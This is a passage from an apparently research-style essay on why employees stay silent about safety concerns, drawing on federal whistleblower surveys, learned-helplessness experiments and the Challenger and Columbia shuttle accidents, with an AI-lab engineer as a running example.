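Reporting rates also varied with the kind of wrongdoing. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 figures, about 35% of observers named waste from a badly managed programme as the most serious thing they had seen, and only about 5% named a danger to public health or safety. Of those who had seen a danger, 78% reported it, compared with 52% for badly managed programmes and 41% for unnecessary or deficient purchases. The futility figures therefore come largely from people who had watched their agency waste money. The board did not break down the reasons for silence by type of wrongdoing, so the few who kept quiet about a danger may have had a different mix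 of reasons.

The engineer with the flawed capability test is somewhere between these cases. The possible harm is grave, which should push her to report, but she has found only a reason for doubt, not a danger anyone can point to. In 2010, the most common concern was whether one had enough proof (74%). Weak proof makes a report less likely to succeed and more likely to embarrass the person making it, so it adds to both futility and fear. In 1992, only 15% of silent observers said they lacked the evidence to report. The questions differ, but people judging a real case may be surer of what they have seen than people imagining one. Safety concerns about AI often involve a risk that nobody has yet observed, so lack of proof may silence more people in a lab than it did in those agencies.

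### Why silence is more than a lack of voice

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, tested the usual assumption that people who speak up a lot withhold little. They began with a meta-analysis, which covered 162 papers according to Psych Safety, and found an average correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence. If both follow a bell curve, about 45% of people who speak up more than average also withhold more than average, compared with 55% of those who speak up less.

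People can speak up often and still withhold a lot because they have many concerns. Suppose one engineer has twenty concerns in a year, raises fifteen and withholds five, while a colleague has four, raises two and withholds two. The first engineer speaks up more than her colleague and also withholds more. Some Selected Stories reports that 42% of respondents in the survey by Detert, Burris and Harrison seemed communicative but admitted to withholding information. A manager who hears from an engineer every day therefore can't assume that she is withholding nothing.

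Sherf and colleagues also compared perceived impact with psychological safety. Perceived impact, the sense that one's opinions matter and can bring about change, is close to perceived efficacy. It was more strongly related to voice than to silence, and the reverse was true of psychological safety. Both results held in a panel study that surveyed the same people repeatedly over six months.

To explain these results, Sherf and colleagues drew on a theory that people have separate motivational systems for pursuing rewards and avoiding threats. On this account, the prospect of making a difference engages the reward system and encourages people to speak, while danger engages the threat system and makes them hold back. Burnout was significantly more strongly associated with silence than with voice, which is some further evidence that the two are distinct. If silence were simply low voice, the two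 associations should be equally strong.

Fear and futility may both cause silence. The results concern how much people speak up and withhold in general. But an engineer either raises a particular concern or doesn't, so anything that makes her less willing to raise it makes her more likely to stay silent. The two beliefs also differ only in degree, so perceived impact may still be somewhat related to silence.

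Measures of silence may miss part of the effect of futility. They count only what employees intentionally withhold, according to Research Square, so an engineer too resigned to form a concern would have a lower voice score but not necessarily a higher silence score. A frightened engineer who knowingly keeps a concern to herself would be counted as silent. Another meta-analysis, *When is silence golden*, found that silence's associations with other factors varied by the type of silence, so a single score for all silence could mix resigned people with frightened ones.

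Sherf and colleagues' results can also differ from the federal surveys because the board asked only silent observers for their reasons. A reason can be common among people who stay silent and nearly as common among those who speak. Suppose 60% of the people who kept quiet thought nothing would be done, and so did 55% of those who reported. Suppose also that 35% of the silent feared retaliation, compared with 10% of those who reported. Futility would then be the more common reason for silence, but fear would be a much better predictor of who stays silent. To find out whether this was true of the agencies, the board would have had to ask the people who reported about their doubts as well.

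### People who reported despite their doubts

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at people who did report. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, including what had encouraged and discouraged the whistleblower.

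In 40 to 83% of cases, people doubted that anyone would act on their report, and in 43 to 83% they feared retaliation. The ranges are wide because it was often unclear from the sources what had held someone back.

| Discouraging factor | Present | Absent | Unclear | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that action would follow | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |

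The lower figure is correct if the factor was absent from every unclear case, and the upper figure is correct if it was present in all of them. Among the cases with a clear answer, doubt was present in 12 of 17 (about 71%) and fear in 13 of 18 (about 72%), which is effectively a tie with so few cases. But the clear cases may not resemble the others. A journalist writing about a whistleblower is likely to ask about threats, and may never ask whether the person expected anyone to listen.

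The fear was often justified, since 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Lesser-known whistleblowers probably fare somewhat better. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 survey of federal employees, 37% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisal or been threatened with it.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside, so at least ten of the fifteen who began inside went on to report outside it. We would expect this if people turn to outsiders after losing hope in their managers. But the way the cases were selected could produce the same pattern, because someone whose manager fixes the problem at once is unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

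The same selection prevents the study from showing what silences others. Everyone in it reported, so whatever doubts they had did not stop them. Suppose that in each of two organisations, 100 employees see wrongdoing and ten report it, including four who doubted that anyone would act. In the first organisation, 40 of the 100 employees had that doubt, so doubters reported at the same rate as everyone else (four out of 40, and six out of 60). In the second, 90 had it, and only four of them reported, compared with six of the ten who trusted the organisation. Doubt had no effect in the first organisation and a large effect in the second, but a researcher who studied only the whistleblowers would find that 40% of them had doubts in both.

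Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They gathered some information on colleagues who kept quiet and used it in judging motives, but did not release it because it was too sparse and imprecise. Their cases do show that doubt does not always silence people. At least twelve people reported even though they had reason to think that nobody would act. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, usually alongside other motives, which may help explain why they went ahead.

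### When futility and fear reinforce each other

The surveys let people choose both futility and fear, and both probably apply to many of them. Milliken and colleagues interviewed an employee who had heard how the boss responded to a coworker's complaint. She concluded that she "wouldn't get anywhere" and would only make herself look bad. Together, the two beliefs can silence someone even if neither would do so alone. Under the decision rule, a person may make a risky complaint that has a good chance of success, or a hopeless one that is safe, but stay silent when a complaint is both risky and hopeless.

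Futility can also increase fear. If a report succeeds, the manager responsible for the problem may lose the power to punish the person who made it. If it fails, that manager stays in charge and knows who complained. An engineer who expects her report to be ignored therefore has more reason to worry about her next appraisal.

Fear can in turn be a fear of losing future influence. Milliken and colleagues suggest that someone with a reputation as a troublemaker loses credibility, then drops out of important discussions and finds it harder to get colleagues to cooperate. This part of their paper is speculative, but such a calculation could matter in an AI lab. If the engineer expects a more dangerous model next year, she might stay quiet about a doubtful test now so that people will listen to her then. A survey would probably record this as fear about her reputation, although she wants to protect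 her ability to change something later.

These links make it hard to predict what protection against retaliation will do. It should do little for people who expect speaking up to change nothing, unless they take it as a sign that management wants to hear from them. In 1992, 59% of observers who stayed silent named futility as a reason. If their answers are accurate, protection alone would have left most of them with a reason not to speak, and a promise to act on reports, without protection, would have left a third of them afraid of retaliation.

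The federal record gives this view some support. Congress first protected federal whistleblowers by law in 1978, but the Merit Systems Protection Board found no measurable progress in reporting between 1980 and 1983. Fear had grown among those who stayed silent, so the law may not have made people feel safer. The record is therefore a poor test of how reduced fear affects reporting.

Congress strengthened the law in 1989, and by 1992 half of observers reported what they had seen, up from 30% in 1983. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought the new law and agencies' programmes that involved staff in solving problems might both have contributed. The law alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since 87% of employees who had seen wrongdoing said their agency had never told them about their rights. Those who believed their rights would help them were no more likely to report than others, unless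 they also knew those rights very well. Meanwhile, the share of people who said they had suffered or been threatened with retaliation after reporting rose from 24% to 37%.

Reporting thus increased while retaliation apparently became more common, which suggests that employees weren't reporting more because it had become safer. They may instead have grown more confident that managers would act. The share of all observers who kept quiet and cited futility fell from about 43% to 30%. But the share who kept quiet and cited risk or retaliation also fell, from about 24% to 17%, so the figures don't show which change mattered more.

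Anonymity is also harder to provide in a lab than in a large government department. In 2010, 80% of federal employees said that being able to report anonymously was important to them. But one inspector general whom the Merit Systems Protection Board consulted advised against anonymous reporting when only a few people know about the problem. If the engineer is one of five people who have seen the logs, her manager could probably guess who reported the test. Anonymity may also make her report less effective, because nobody can ask her to explain the analysis.

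According to Gaskell's *Why People Don't Always Speak Up At Work*, Sherf and colleagues conclude that organisations may need one set of measures to encourage voice, by showing employees that their input has an effect, and another to reduce silence, by making speaking up less risky. Beri and Baker likewise recommend that an AI whistleblower office protect people who make reports and have enough staff to act on them. They cite complaints that the US securities regulator has only 30 to 50 employees to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. If an office guaranteed safety but left most reports unread, people would come to it expecting a response and then have good reason to doubt that they would get one.

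## How do people come to believe that speaking up is useless?

People can come to believe that speaking up is useless because their own reports had no effect. They can also pick up the belief from colleagues, infer it from never hearing what became of a report, or bring it from an earlier job. The best-known explanation is learned helplessness, in which people become passive after repeatedly experiencing events they could not control. Psychologists first demonstrated it in dogs, and two of them have since revised their account of what the dogs learned.

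### Shocks that a dog could or could not stop

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, each of which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group received the same number of shocks in the same harness, but their panels did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group had taken, on average, to end the corresponding one, so the two groups differed only in whether they could stop the shocks. The third group received no shocks.

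A day later, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier, and it had ten chances to do so.

| Group | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
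| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape group did about as well as the dogs that had never been shocked, so the shocks alone could not explain the yoked group's passivity. Most of the yoked dogs had stopped pressing the panels after about 30 shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that shocks ended regardless of what they did, and that they expected the same in the box. Giving up was reasonable in the harness, but the dogs could have escaped the shocks in the box.

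Escaping a shock once often didn't correct the mistake. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier, which ended the shock, and then sat through the next one. A week later, five of the six most passive dogs didn't escape in any of ten further trials.

In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs practise escaping in the box before giving them inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, these dogs pressed the useless panels more than dogs without the practice. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had received no harness shocks. Another nine dogs first received shocks in the box that jumping could not stop, and this did not protect them from the effects of the harness shocks. Experience of control, rather than familiarity with the box or with shocks, had protected the first group.

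### People who stopped trying to turn off a noise

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a similar experiment with 96 psychology students and a loud tone. He told two groups that they could do something to stop the tone. Pressing a button worked for one group and did nothing for the other, while a third group skipped this stage. All the students then had 18 trials in which they could stop the tone by sliding a knob to one end of a box, with the correct end alternating between trials. Students who had faced the useless button failed on more than half of the trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

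In Hiroto's experiment, students with the useless button heard five seconds of noise per trial, while those who could stop it heard an average of 1.4 seconds, so extra stress might explain some of the difference in results. However, both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant.

Hiroto also told half of the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that he controlled the solution and they could only guess. Those told they were guessing prevented the tone from sounding about half as often as the others (3.2 times out of 18, compared with 6.1), but they did not fail to stop it any more often. Hearing that somebody else controls the outcome can therefore be enough to make someone less active. An engineer whose manager tells her that the launch date is "a leadership decision" is being told much the same thing.

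Helplessness also carried over between very different tasks. Across four experiments in Hiroto and Seligman (1975), students who had faced inescapable noise or unsolvable problems later did worse both at stopping noise and at solving anagrams. If the same is true at work, an employee who failed to change a launch date might stop raising concerns about things that are much easier to change.

But lack of control does not always make people passive. Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave students random feedback on a learning task, expecting it to make them helpless. Instead, these students later tried harder than others to control something unpleasant. Roth and Bootzin suggested that the effect might depend on how much experience of lacking control a person has had. An engineer whose first memo fails may write a better one, and give up only after further failures.

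### How one person explains a rejected warning

After a failure, some people give up everywhere and others only in one place, a difference the original theory of learned helplessness did not explain. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) argues that it depends on how people explain the failure to themselves. A researcher who receives a scathing rejection from a journal may think "I am stupid" or "The consulting editor is stupid", and the first explanation is much worse for her next paper.

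Abramson and colleagues classified explanations by whether the cause is internal (in oneself) or external (in circumstances that would defeat others too), stable or temporary, and global (affecting many situations) or specific to one. Suppose the engineer warns her manager that the capability test cut off the model's long answers, and the manager refuses to delay the launch. Combining the three distinctions gives eight ways she could explain the refusal.

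| Cause | Global | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, stable | "I'm bad at arguing for safety" | "I don't know enough statistics to criticise this test" |
| Internal, unstable | "I've been too tired to write anything well" | "I wrote that memo in a hurry" |
| External, stable | "Management never delays anything for safety" | "The head of testing never accepts criticism of this test" |
| External, unstable | "Nobody is listening to anything this month" | "My manager read it on a bad day" |

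If an employee attributes the rejection of her safety concern to a stable cause, she will expect the same answer next year, and if she thinks the cause is global, she will expect it for other concerns too. Attributing the rejection to an internal cause, such as her own statistics, also lowers her self-esteem, but she may still believe that a colleague could make the case. If she decides instead that management never delays anything for safety, she may stay silent about every hazard for years while remaining confident in her own analysis.

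An engineer can rarely tell from one refusal which explanation is right. By this reasoning, how a manager refuses matters almost as much as the decision. A reply such as "We can't move this launch, but we'll remove the length limit and rerun the test next week" suggests that the cause is specific and temporary. If the manager just says no, or doesn't reply, the engineer has to guess the cause.

Experimental support for this revision is mixed. Abramson and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Roth and Kubal in which students failed one task and then went to what they thought was a separate experiment. Students who were told that the first task was a good predictor of college grades did worse in the second experiment than students who were told that the task was only an experiment in learning. Failing a task that predicted grades presumably suggested a more global cause, but Roth and Kubal did not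 measure what the students thought. Abramson and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations of such results had to be made after the fact.

*Learned helplessness and the detection of contingency*, a later study, measured these beliefs and found less support for the theory. Students heard bursts of noise that they could not stop and received varying amounts of false feedback that they had succeeded. The more success the feedback reported, the more control they thought they had, but this belief did not predict how well they later solved anagrams. None of the three questions about how they explained the outcome predicted their performance either. This is a serious problem for a theory in which beliefs about control cause the passivity.

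Research on employee voice gives more support to the idea that stable causes discourage people. *Implicit theories of leadership malleability* (Zhang and Haselhuhn, 2026) reports four studies of whether employees think leaders' characteristics can change. Those who thought so were more inclined to speak up, and the perceived efficacy of speaking up accounted for the link. If an employee thinks her boss's stubbornness is permanent, she sees it as a stable external cause. The link was weaker for warnings than for suggestions, so it may matter less for the engineer raising a concern than for a colleague suggesting a better test.

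### What the dogs had really learned

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They had thought that animals are active at first and learn to be passive from uncontrollable shocks. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the work on rats that changed their minds.

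In these experiments, some rats could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel, while others received identical shocks they could not stop. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which inhibits escape and increases fear. When a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the activity of those cells. Researchers tested this explanation by switching off the prefrontal region in rats that had control. The rats still turned the wheel as well as before, but later behaved as helplessly as rats without control. When the researchers instead activated the region in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally.

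Having control was therefore not enough to protect a rat. Its brain also had to register that its action made the difference. Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing two probabilities, the chance of an outcome if one acts and the chance of the same outcome if one doesn't. For the engineer, the difference between them is

p = P(rerun if she reports) − P(rerun if she does not)

which is the same p as in the decision rule. If the lab reruns 30% of the tests that staff question and 30% of those that nobody questions, p is zero, although the engineer will see 30% of her requests followed by a rerun. If it reruns only 5% of unquestioned tests, p is 25 percentage points. To learn this, she needs to know what happens to tests that nobody questions, or to hear from the testing team that her report was the reason for the rerun.

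Baratta and colleagues conclude that therapy should focus less on undoing the effects of uncontrollable events and more on building experience of control. Applied to speaking up, this suggests that removing a dismissive manager or apologising for past neglect would not be enough. Staff would also need to raise concerns and see them change something.

Some older experiments with people support this advice. In one, described by Abramson and colleagues, people who had been exposed to inescapable noise solved either four or twelve problems, and afterwards escaped noise normally. In another, by Teasdale, recalling past successes changed how people explained an earlier failure as much as real successes did, but only real successes improved their performance. An engineer who has given up may therefore gain little from a presentation about concerns the lab once acted on, and more from a proper answer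 to the next concern she raises.

But someone who has given up may never raise the next concern. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) dealt with this problem by repeatedly forcing passive dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs recovered. A lab could do a milder version of this by asking each person who worked on a test, by name, for the test's worst flaw before every launch, and then telling them what it did about their answer. A form that staff fill in out of habit might not work, because control protected the rats only when they learned it through the brain system that tracks the consequences of actions, not the one that forms habits.

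Early experience may matter most. Rats that could control shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later, as adults. For an employee, the equivalent might be the first concern she raises after joining. But this result comes from male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel equally well, but having control didn't protect them, apparently because they relied on the habit system. An ignored memo is also very different from an electric shock, and Baratta and colleagues call their own application to people speculative.

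### Giving up after a few bad results

The effects of inescapable shock normally last only two or three days in animals, while employees can believe for years that speaking up is useless. One likely reason is that people who stop speaking up also stop getting evidence about whether it works. Suppose managers act on 60% of concerns, and a new employee gives up if they ignore her first two. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so about one new employee in six would give up even though managers act on most concerns. Unless someone else tells her, she will never find out that her first two attempts were unlucky.

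An employee can also give up after a single attempt. An information systems worker told Milliken and colleagues that when he raised a concern about some policies, he was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. This, he said, "has made me go into a detached mode". He would have pursued the matter if he could have afforded to risk his job, so he had learned that speaking up was dangerous more than that it was useless.

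People can come to believe that reporting is useless even when their reports succeed, if nobody tells them the result. If managers act on 40% of an employee's reports but tell her so in only a quarter of those cases, she will see a success rate of 10%. The engineer might complain about the length limit, hear nothing, and never learn that another team removed it from the next version of the test. In terms of p, she would have control but be unable to detect it.

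Employees who have never reported anything can learn from colleagues' experience that speaking up is useless. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed that silence is often organisation-wide because employees work out together what it means when management ignores or rejects what they raise. They called the result a climate of silence, a shared perception that speaking up is futile, dangerous or both.

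*Sounds of Silence*, a later summary of Morrison and Milliken's theory, gives two main causes of employee silence, which are senior managers' fear of negative feedback and their rarely stated beliefs that employees look after themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and provide few channels for criticism. Staff conclude that their opinions don't matter and become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' belief that staff only look after themselves. Managers may then take the silence for agreement.

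This shared belief can easily be more pessimistic than the facts justify. Morrison and Milliken give the example of a few employees who comment on a policy change, get no response, and conclude that management ignores all comments. Similarly, if someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events and pass the story on. Repetition makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. An engineer who hears about the same ignored memo from five colleagues may think she knows of five separate cases.

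Morrison and Milliken expect the belief that speaking up is useless to spread fastest where staff resemble one another, stay for a long time and depend on one another's work. A small, close safety team could meet all three conditions, in which case both accurate and mistaken warnings about management would spread quickly within it. They also think lost trust is extremely hard to restore, and suggest bringing in new senior managers as one way to signal a break with the past. Their account is a theory, and they offer little direct evidence of how these beliefs spread.

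Shin and Kim (2026), in *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, surveyed 346 employees of digital platform companies in South Korea. Those who thought their colleagues saw speaking up as useless or risky scored higher on learned helplessness, and the more helpless they felt, the more they wanted to leave. But the survey was done only once and relied entirely on employees' own answers, so feeling helpless may have led employees to take a darker view of their company. The measures of climate and helplessness also overlap, because believing that speaking up changes nothing is close to what helplessness means.

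### Rules that people never test

People can also consider speaking up unwise without any bad experience at their current company. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and later surveys to study the taken-for-granted beliefs behind this reluctance. In Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, these are beliefs that employees have absorbed from dealing with authority over time, so an engineer may have acquired hers from a doctoral supervisor or a parent. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary of Detert and Edmondson's paper, lists five of them:

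- Suggesting a change to something criticises whoever is responsible for it.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

All five rules could keep the engineer quiet. Her finding reflects badly on whoever designed the test, she can't yet show that the cut-off answers changed the result, and escalating it would mean bypassing her manager. Raising it in the launch meeting could embarrass him, and if she believes the last rule, she would also expect speaking up to hurt her career.

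Only the rule about data has much to do with perceived efficacy, since people may assume that managers will dismiss a concern that comes without proof. The others are mainly about risk or good manners. Detert and Edmondson found that people do not always experience their reluctance as fear, and that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). An employee who feels this way may have no better name for the feeling, so she might answer on a survey that speaking up would have been pointless.

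These rules last because people who follow them never test them. If the engineer never raises a doubt without proof, she will never see her manager take an unproven doubt seriously. The rules are often sensible, too. A manager who first hears of a flaw in front of the chief executive may well become defensive, and an employee can guess this correctly without having experienced it.

### Helplessness or an accurate judgement?

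Not every employee who has given up on speaking up is helpless. The yoked dogs were right to stop pressing the panels in the harness, and their passivity became a problem only in the box, where jumping worked. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes helplessness as a perceived lack of control even though control might still be possible. An engineer who keeps quiet because the decision to launch really is closed is accurately pessimistic, like the dogs in the harness.

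Abramson and colleagues defined helplessness more broadly, to include anyone who becomes passive because they expect to have no control, whether or not they are right. That definition may suit the study of depression, but it is unhelpful for a lab that wants to hear about hazards, because the remedy depends on whether the belief is true. If staff are right that speaking up is useless, the lab has to change how it makes decisions, and encouraging them to feel more hopeful would only mislead them. But the lab could make that change and still hear nothing if staff wrongly believe that speaking up is useless.

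Whether the belief that speaking up is useless is accurate also depends on whom the employee would tell. Burris et al. (2022), in *Agency to implement voice*, studied how the position and competence of the person an employee speaks to affect what happens next, including whether anyone carries out the idea. An engineer whose own manager can't delay a launch may wrongly assume that nobody can. Still, lab staff can change only so much, so some of their pessimism is likely to be accurate.

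Accurate pessimism is easiest to tell apart from helplessness when speaking up would work. The engineer may be unable to stop this launch, but she could probably get the length limit removed before the next model's test. If she is an accurate pessimist, she will not object to the launch but will raise the limit when the team plans that test, whereas if she is helpless, she will stay silent about both.

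A lab could study this on a larger scale by announcing that its testing team must now either rerun any test an employee questions in writing or explain within a week why it won't, and then publishing the first few results. Researchers could compare employees whose earlier concerns led to no change with newcomers who know as much about the tests. If both groups soon question tests at the same rate, the longer-serving employees were probably right that speaking up was useless under the old rules. If the longer-serving employees still question fewer tests, helplessness is one possible reason.

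Long-serving employees may also be slower to change their minds about speaking up because they have more evidence to outweigh. Suppose employees estimate the chance that a report will succeed by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of past reports plus two. Someone with no experience would estimate 50%, and one success would raise that to 67%. An employee with ten ignored reports would estimate 1 in 12, or about 8%, and one success would raise that only to 2 in 13, or about 15%. Both would be reasoning in the same way, and the longer-serving employee would have good reason to doubt a new reform if she had seen earlier ones lapse.

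Researchers would therefore need to ask employees, before and after the change, how likely they think speaking up is to work, as well as count their reports. An employee whose pessimism was accurate should raise her estimate as the published results accumulate, and she should start to speak up. A helpless employee's estimate should barely move, even if she knows about the results and accepts that the new rule is in force. If an employee's estimate rises but she still says nothing about a serious flaw, the likelier explanations are fear or a norm against telling a boss such things.

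## What happened when engineers in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power raised concerns?

In the two space shuttle accidents, engineers raised concerns, and several stopped only after managers turned them down. Investigators took testimony and collected emails, so the record shows what engineers expected at each step and what happened to their warnings, details that surveys rarely capture.

A concern can fail to change a decision because nobody raises it, because someone raises it but nobody passes it on to the decision-maker, or because the decision-maker hears it and rejects it. Only the first is a case of silence. Encouraging staff to speak up does nothing for a warning that a middle manager doesn't pass on, and better channels do little for one that the top manager has already heard and rejected.

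### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had worried about the joints for some time.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo warning Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, of a possibly disastrous O-ring failure. The memo is now on DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that few people saw it. An attempt to set up a team on the problem had "virtually failed" on 19 July, but the memo led Thiokol to form the team officially, and it first met on 15 August.

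The team did not get everything it needed. Boisjoly later testified that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back into shape. After that, an engineer could reasonably expect a written warning to lead to a meeting, but not to the tests needed to settle the question.

The missing data mattered on 27 January 1986, when forecasters predicted a far colder night than before any previous launch. Thiokol's engineers prepared charts within hours, and that evening 34 people at three sites discussed them by telephone. Lund recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which they had flown. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later heard how this advice changed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that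 he was "appalled" by the reasoning but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, also disputed the reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

During the break, Thompson sketched the joint for Thiokol's managers and gave up when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had leaked past the O-rings on earlier flights, and stopped when he "couldn't get anybody to listen". Senior vice president Jerry Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, NASA manager Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

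Boisjoly gave two reasons for not going further. He thought it futile to repeat a case he had already made, and he believed that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Thiokol engineers who still objected also testified that managers' authority intimidated them and that they lacked the numbers to argue further. Futility, fear and deference all seem to have helped keep the engineers silent at the end of the call, but only after they had argued for hours.

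The engineers may also have underestimated what speaking up once more could achieve. Boisjoly had learned that Thiokol's managers would not listen, but Hardy was on the open line and had just said that he would not overrule Thiokol. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against the launch. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to say after a fatal accident that one would have objected. Still, the engineers probably had a better chance of persuading NASA than of persuading Mason a second time.

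Lund said he changed his mind because the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, the company tried to prove that they would fail and could not. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had to say that he had no data to do so.

The objection also never reached the NASA managers who made the final decision. Reinartz testified that he had chosen not to take it to a higher level. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about bad weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings, an issue he considered settled at his own level. The Presidential Commission concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if those deciding had known all the facts.

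### Silenced engineers, or a risk that had become normal?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, whereas the commission's account has often been read as a story of managers silencing engineers. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits her with most of the chapter in the Columbia board's report that explains how this gradual acceptance happens.

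No such damage was expected under the original design. When it first appeared, engineers studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and accepted the risk. They then treated further damage of the same kind as expected, and every safe return seemed to confirm a safety margin. When worse damage appeared, engineers and managers widened their definition of normal to include it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this use of past experience to "an elastic waistband".

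During a cold launch in January 1985, hot gas eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. Engineers at first took this as a strong warning, but after analysis they judged it less serious, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. Boisjoly himself testified that earlier tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions.

Protecting engineers who speak up and giving them better reporting channels should help if they knew of an intolerable danger and managers suppressed their warnings. But if engineers and managers both considered the damage acceptable, few people had concerns to suppress. Once conditions changed, the engineers had to argue against years of analysis they had helped produce. A confidential hotline would have done little about that, but requiring someone outside the programme to re-examine each accepted flaw might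 have helped.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. By then, Thiokol's engineers had a definite recommendation, and their managers reversed it. The Columbia board also found that booster engineers had expressed growing concern before Challenger, so not everyone had come to see the risk as equally normal. The most senior shuttle managers did not know about a formal launch restriction, imposed because of the O-rings, that Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row.

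### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers who saw the film the next day wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could try to take. They and their colleagues made three requests through different people.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, sent one of the requests on behalf of the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote on 21 January. He sent it to managers in his own engineering department rather than through the mission's chain of command. Partly for that reason, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed.

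The next morning Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, asked several people, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and she had the military's preparations stopped. The Debris Assessment Team then heard that it would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase that most members could not define when investigators asked them. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to assess the damage.

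Rocha drafted a reply calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and citing the slogan on NASA's safety posters, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it, showed it to a colleague and never sent it. He later explained that he did not want to go over his superiors' heads and that, having raised the matter once, he would defer to management. His reluctance to go over their heads is close to one of the unwritten rules that Detert and Edmondson described.

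Low perceived efficacy is clearer in Rocha's response a day later, when Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own department. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he declined because the same managers would still have to agree, and he thought they were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised the request with a flight director anyway. He reported that shuttle managers had said no, and he called the request "a dead issue".

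Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, remembered this differently. He recalled that the flight director was approached at his request, as a second attempt to get the pictures. By his account, then, he tried this channel and it failed, whereas the board's account is that he gave up on it because he expected it to fail. In both versions, his managers gave him good reason to expect another refusal.

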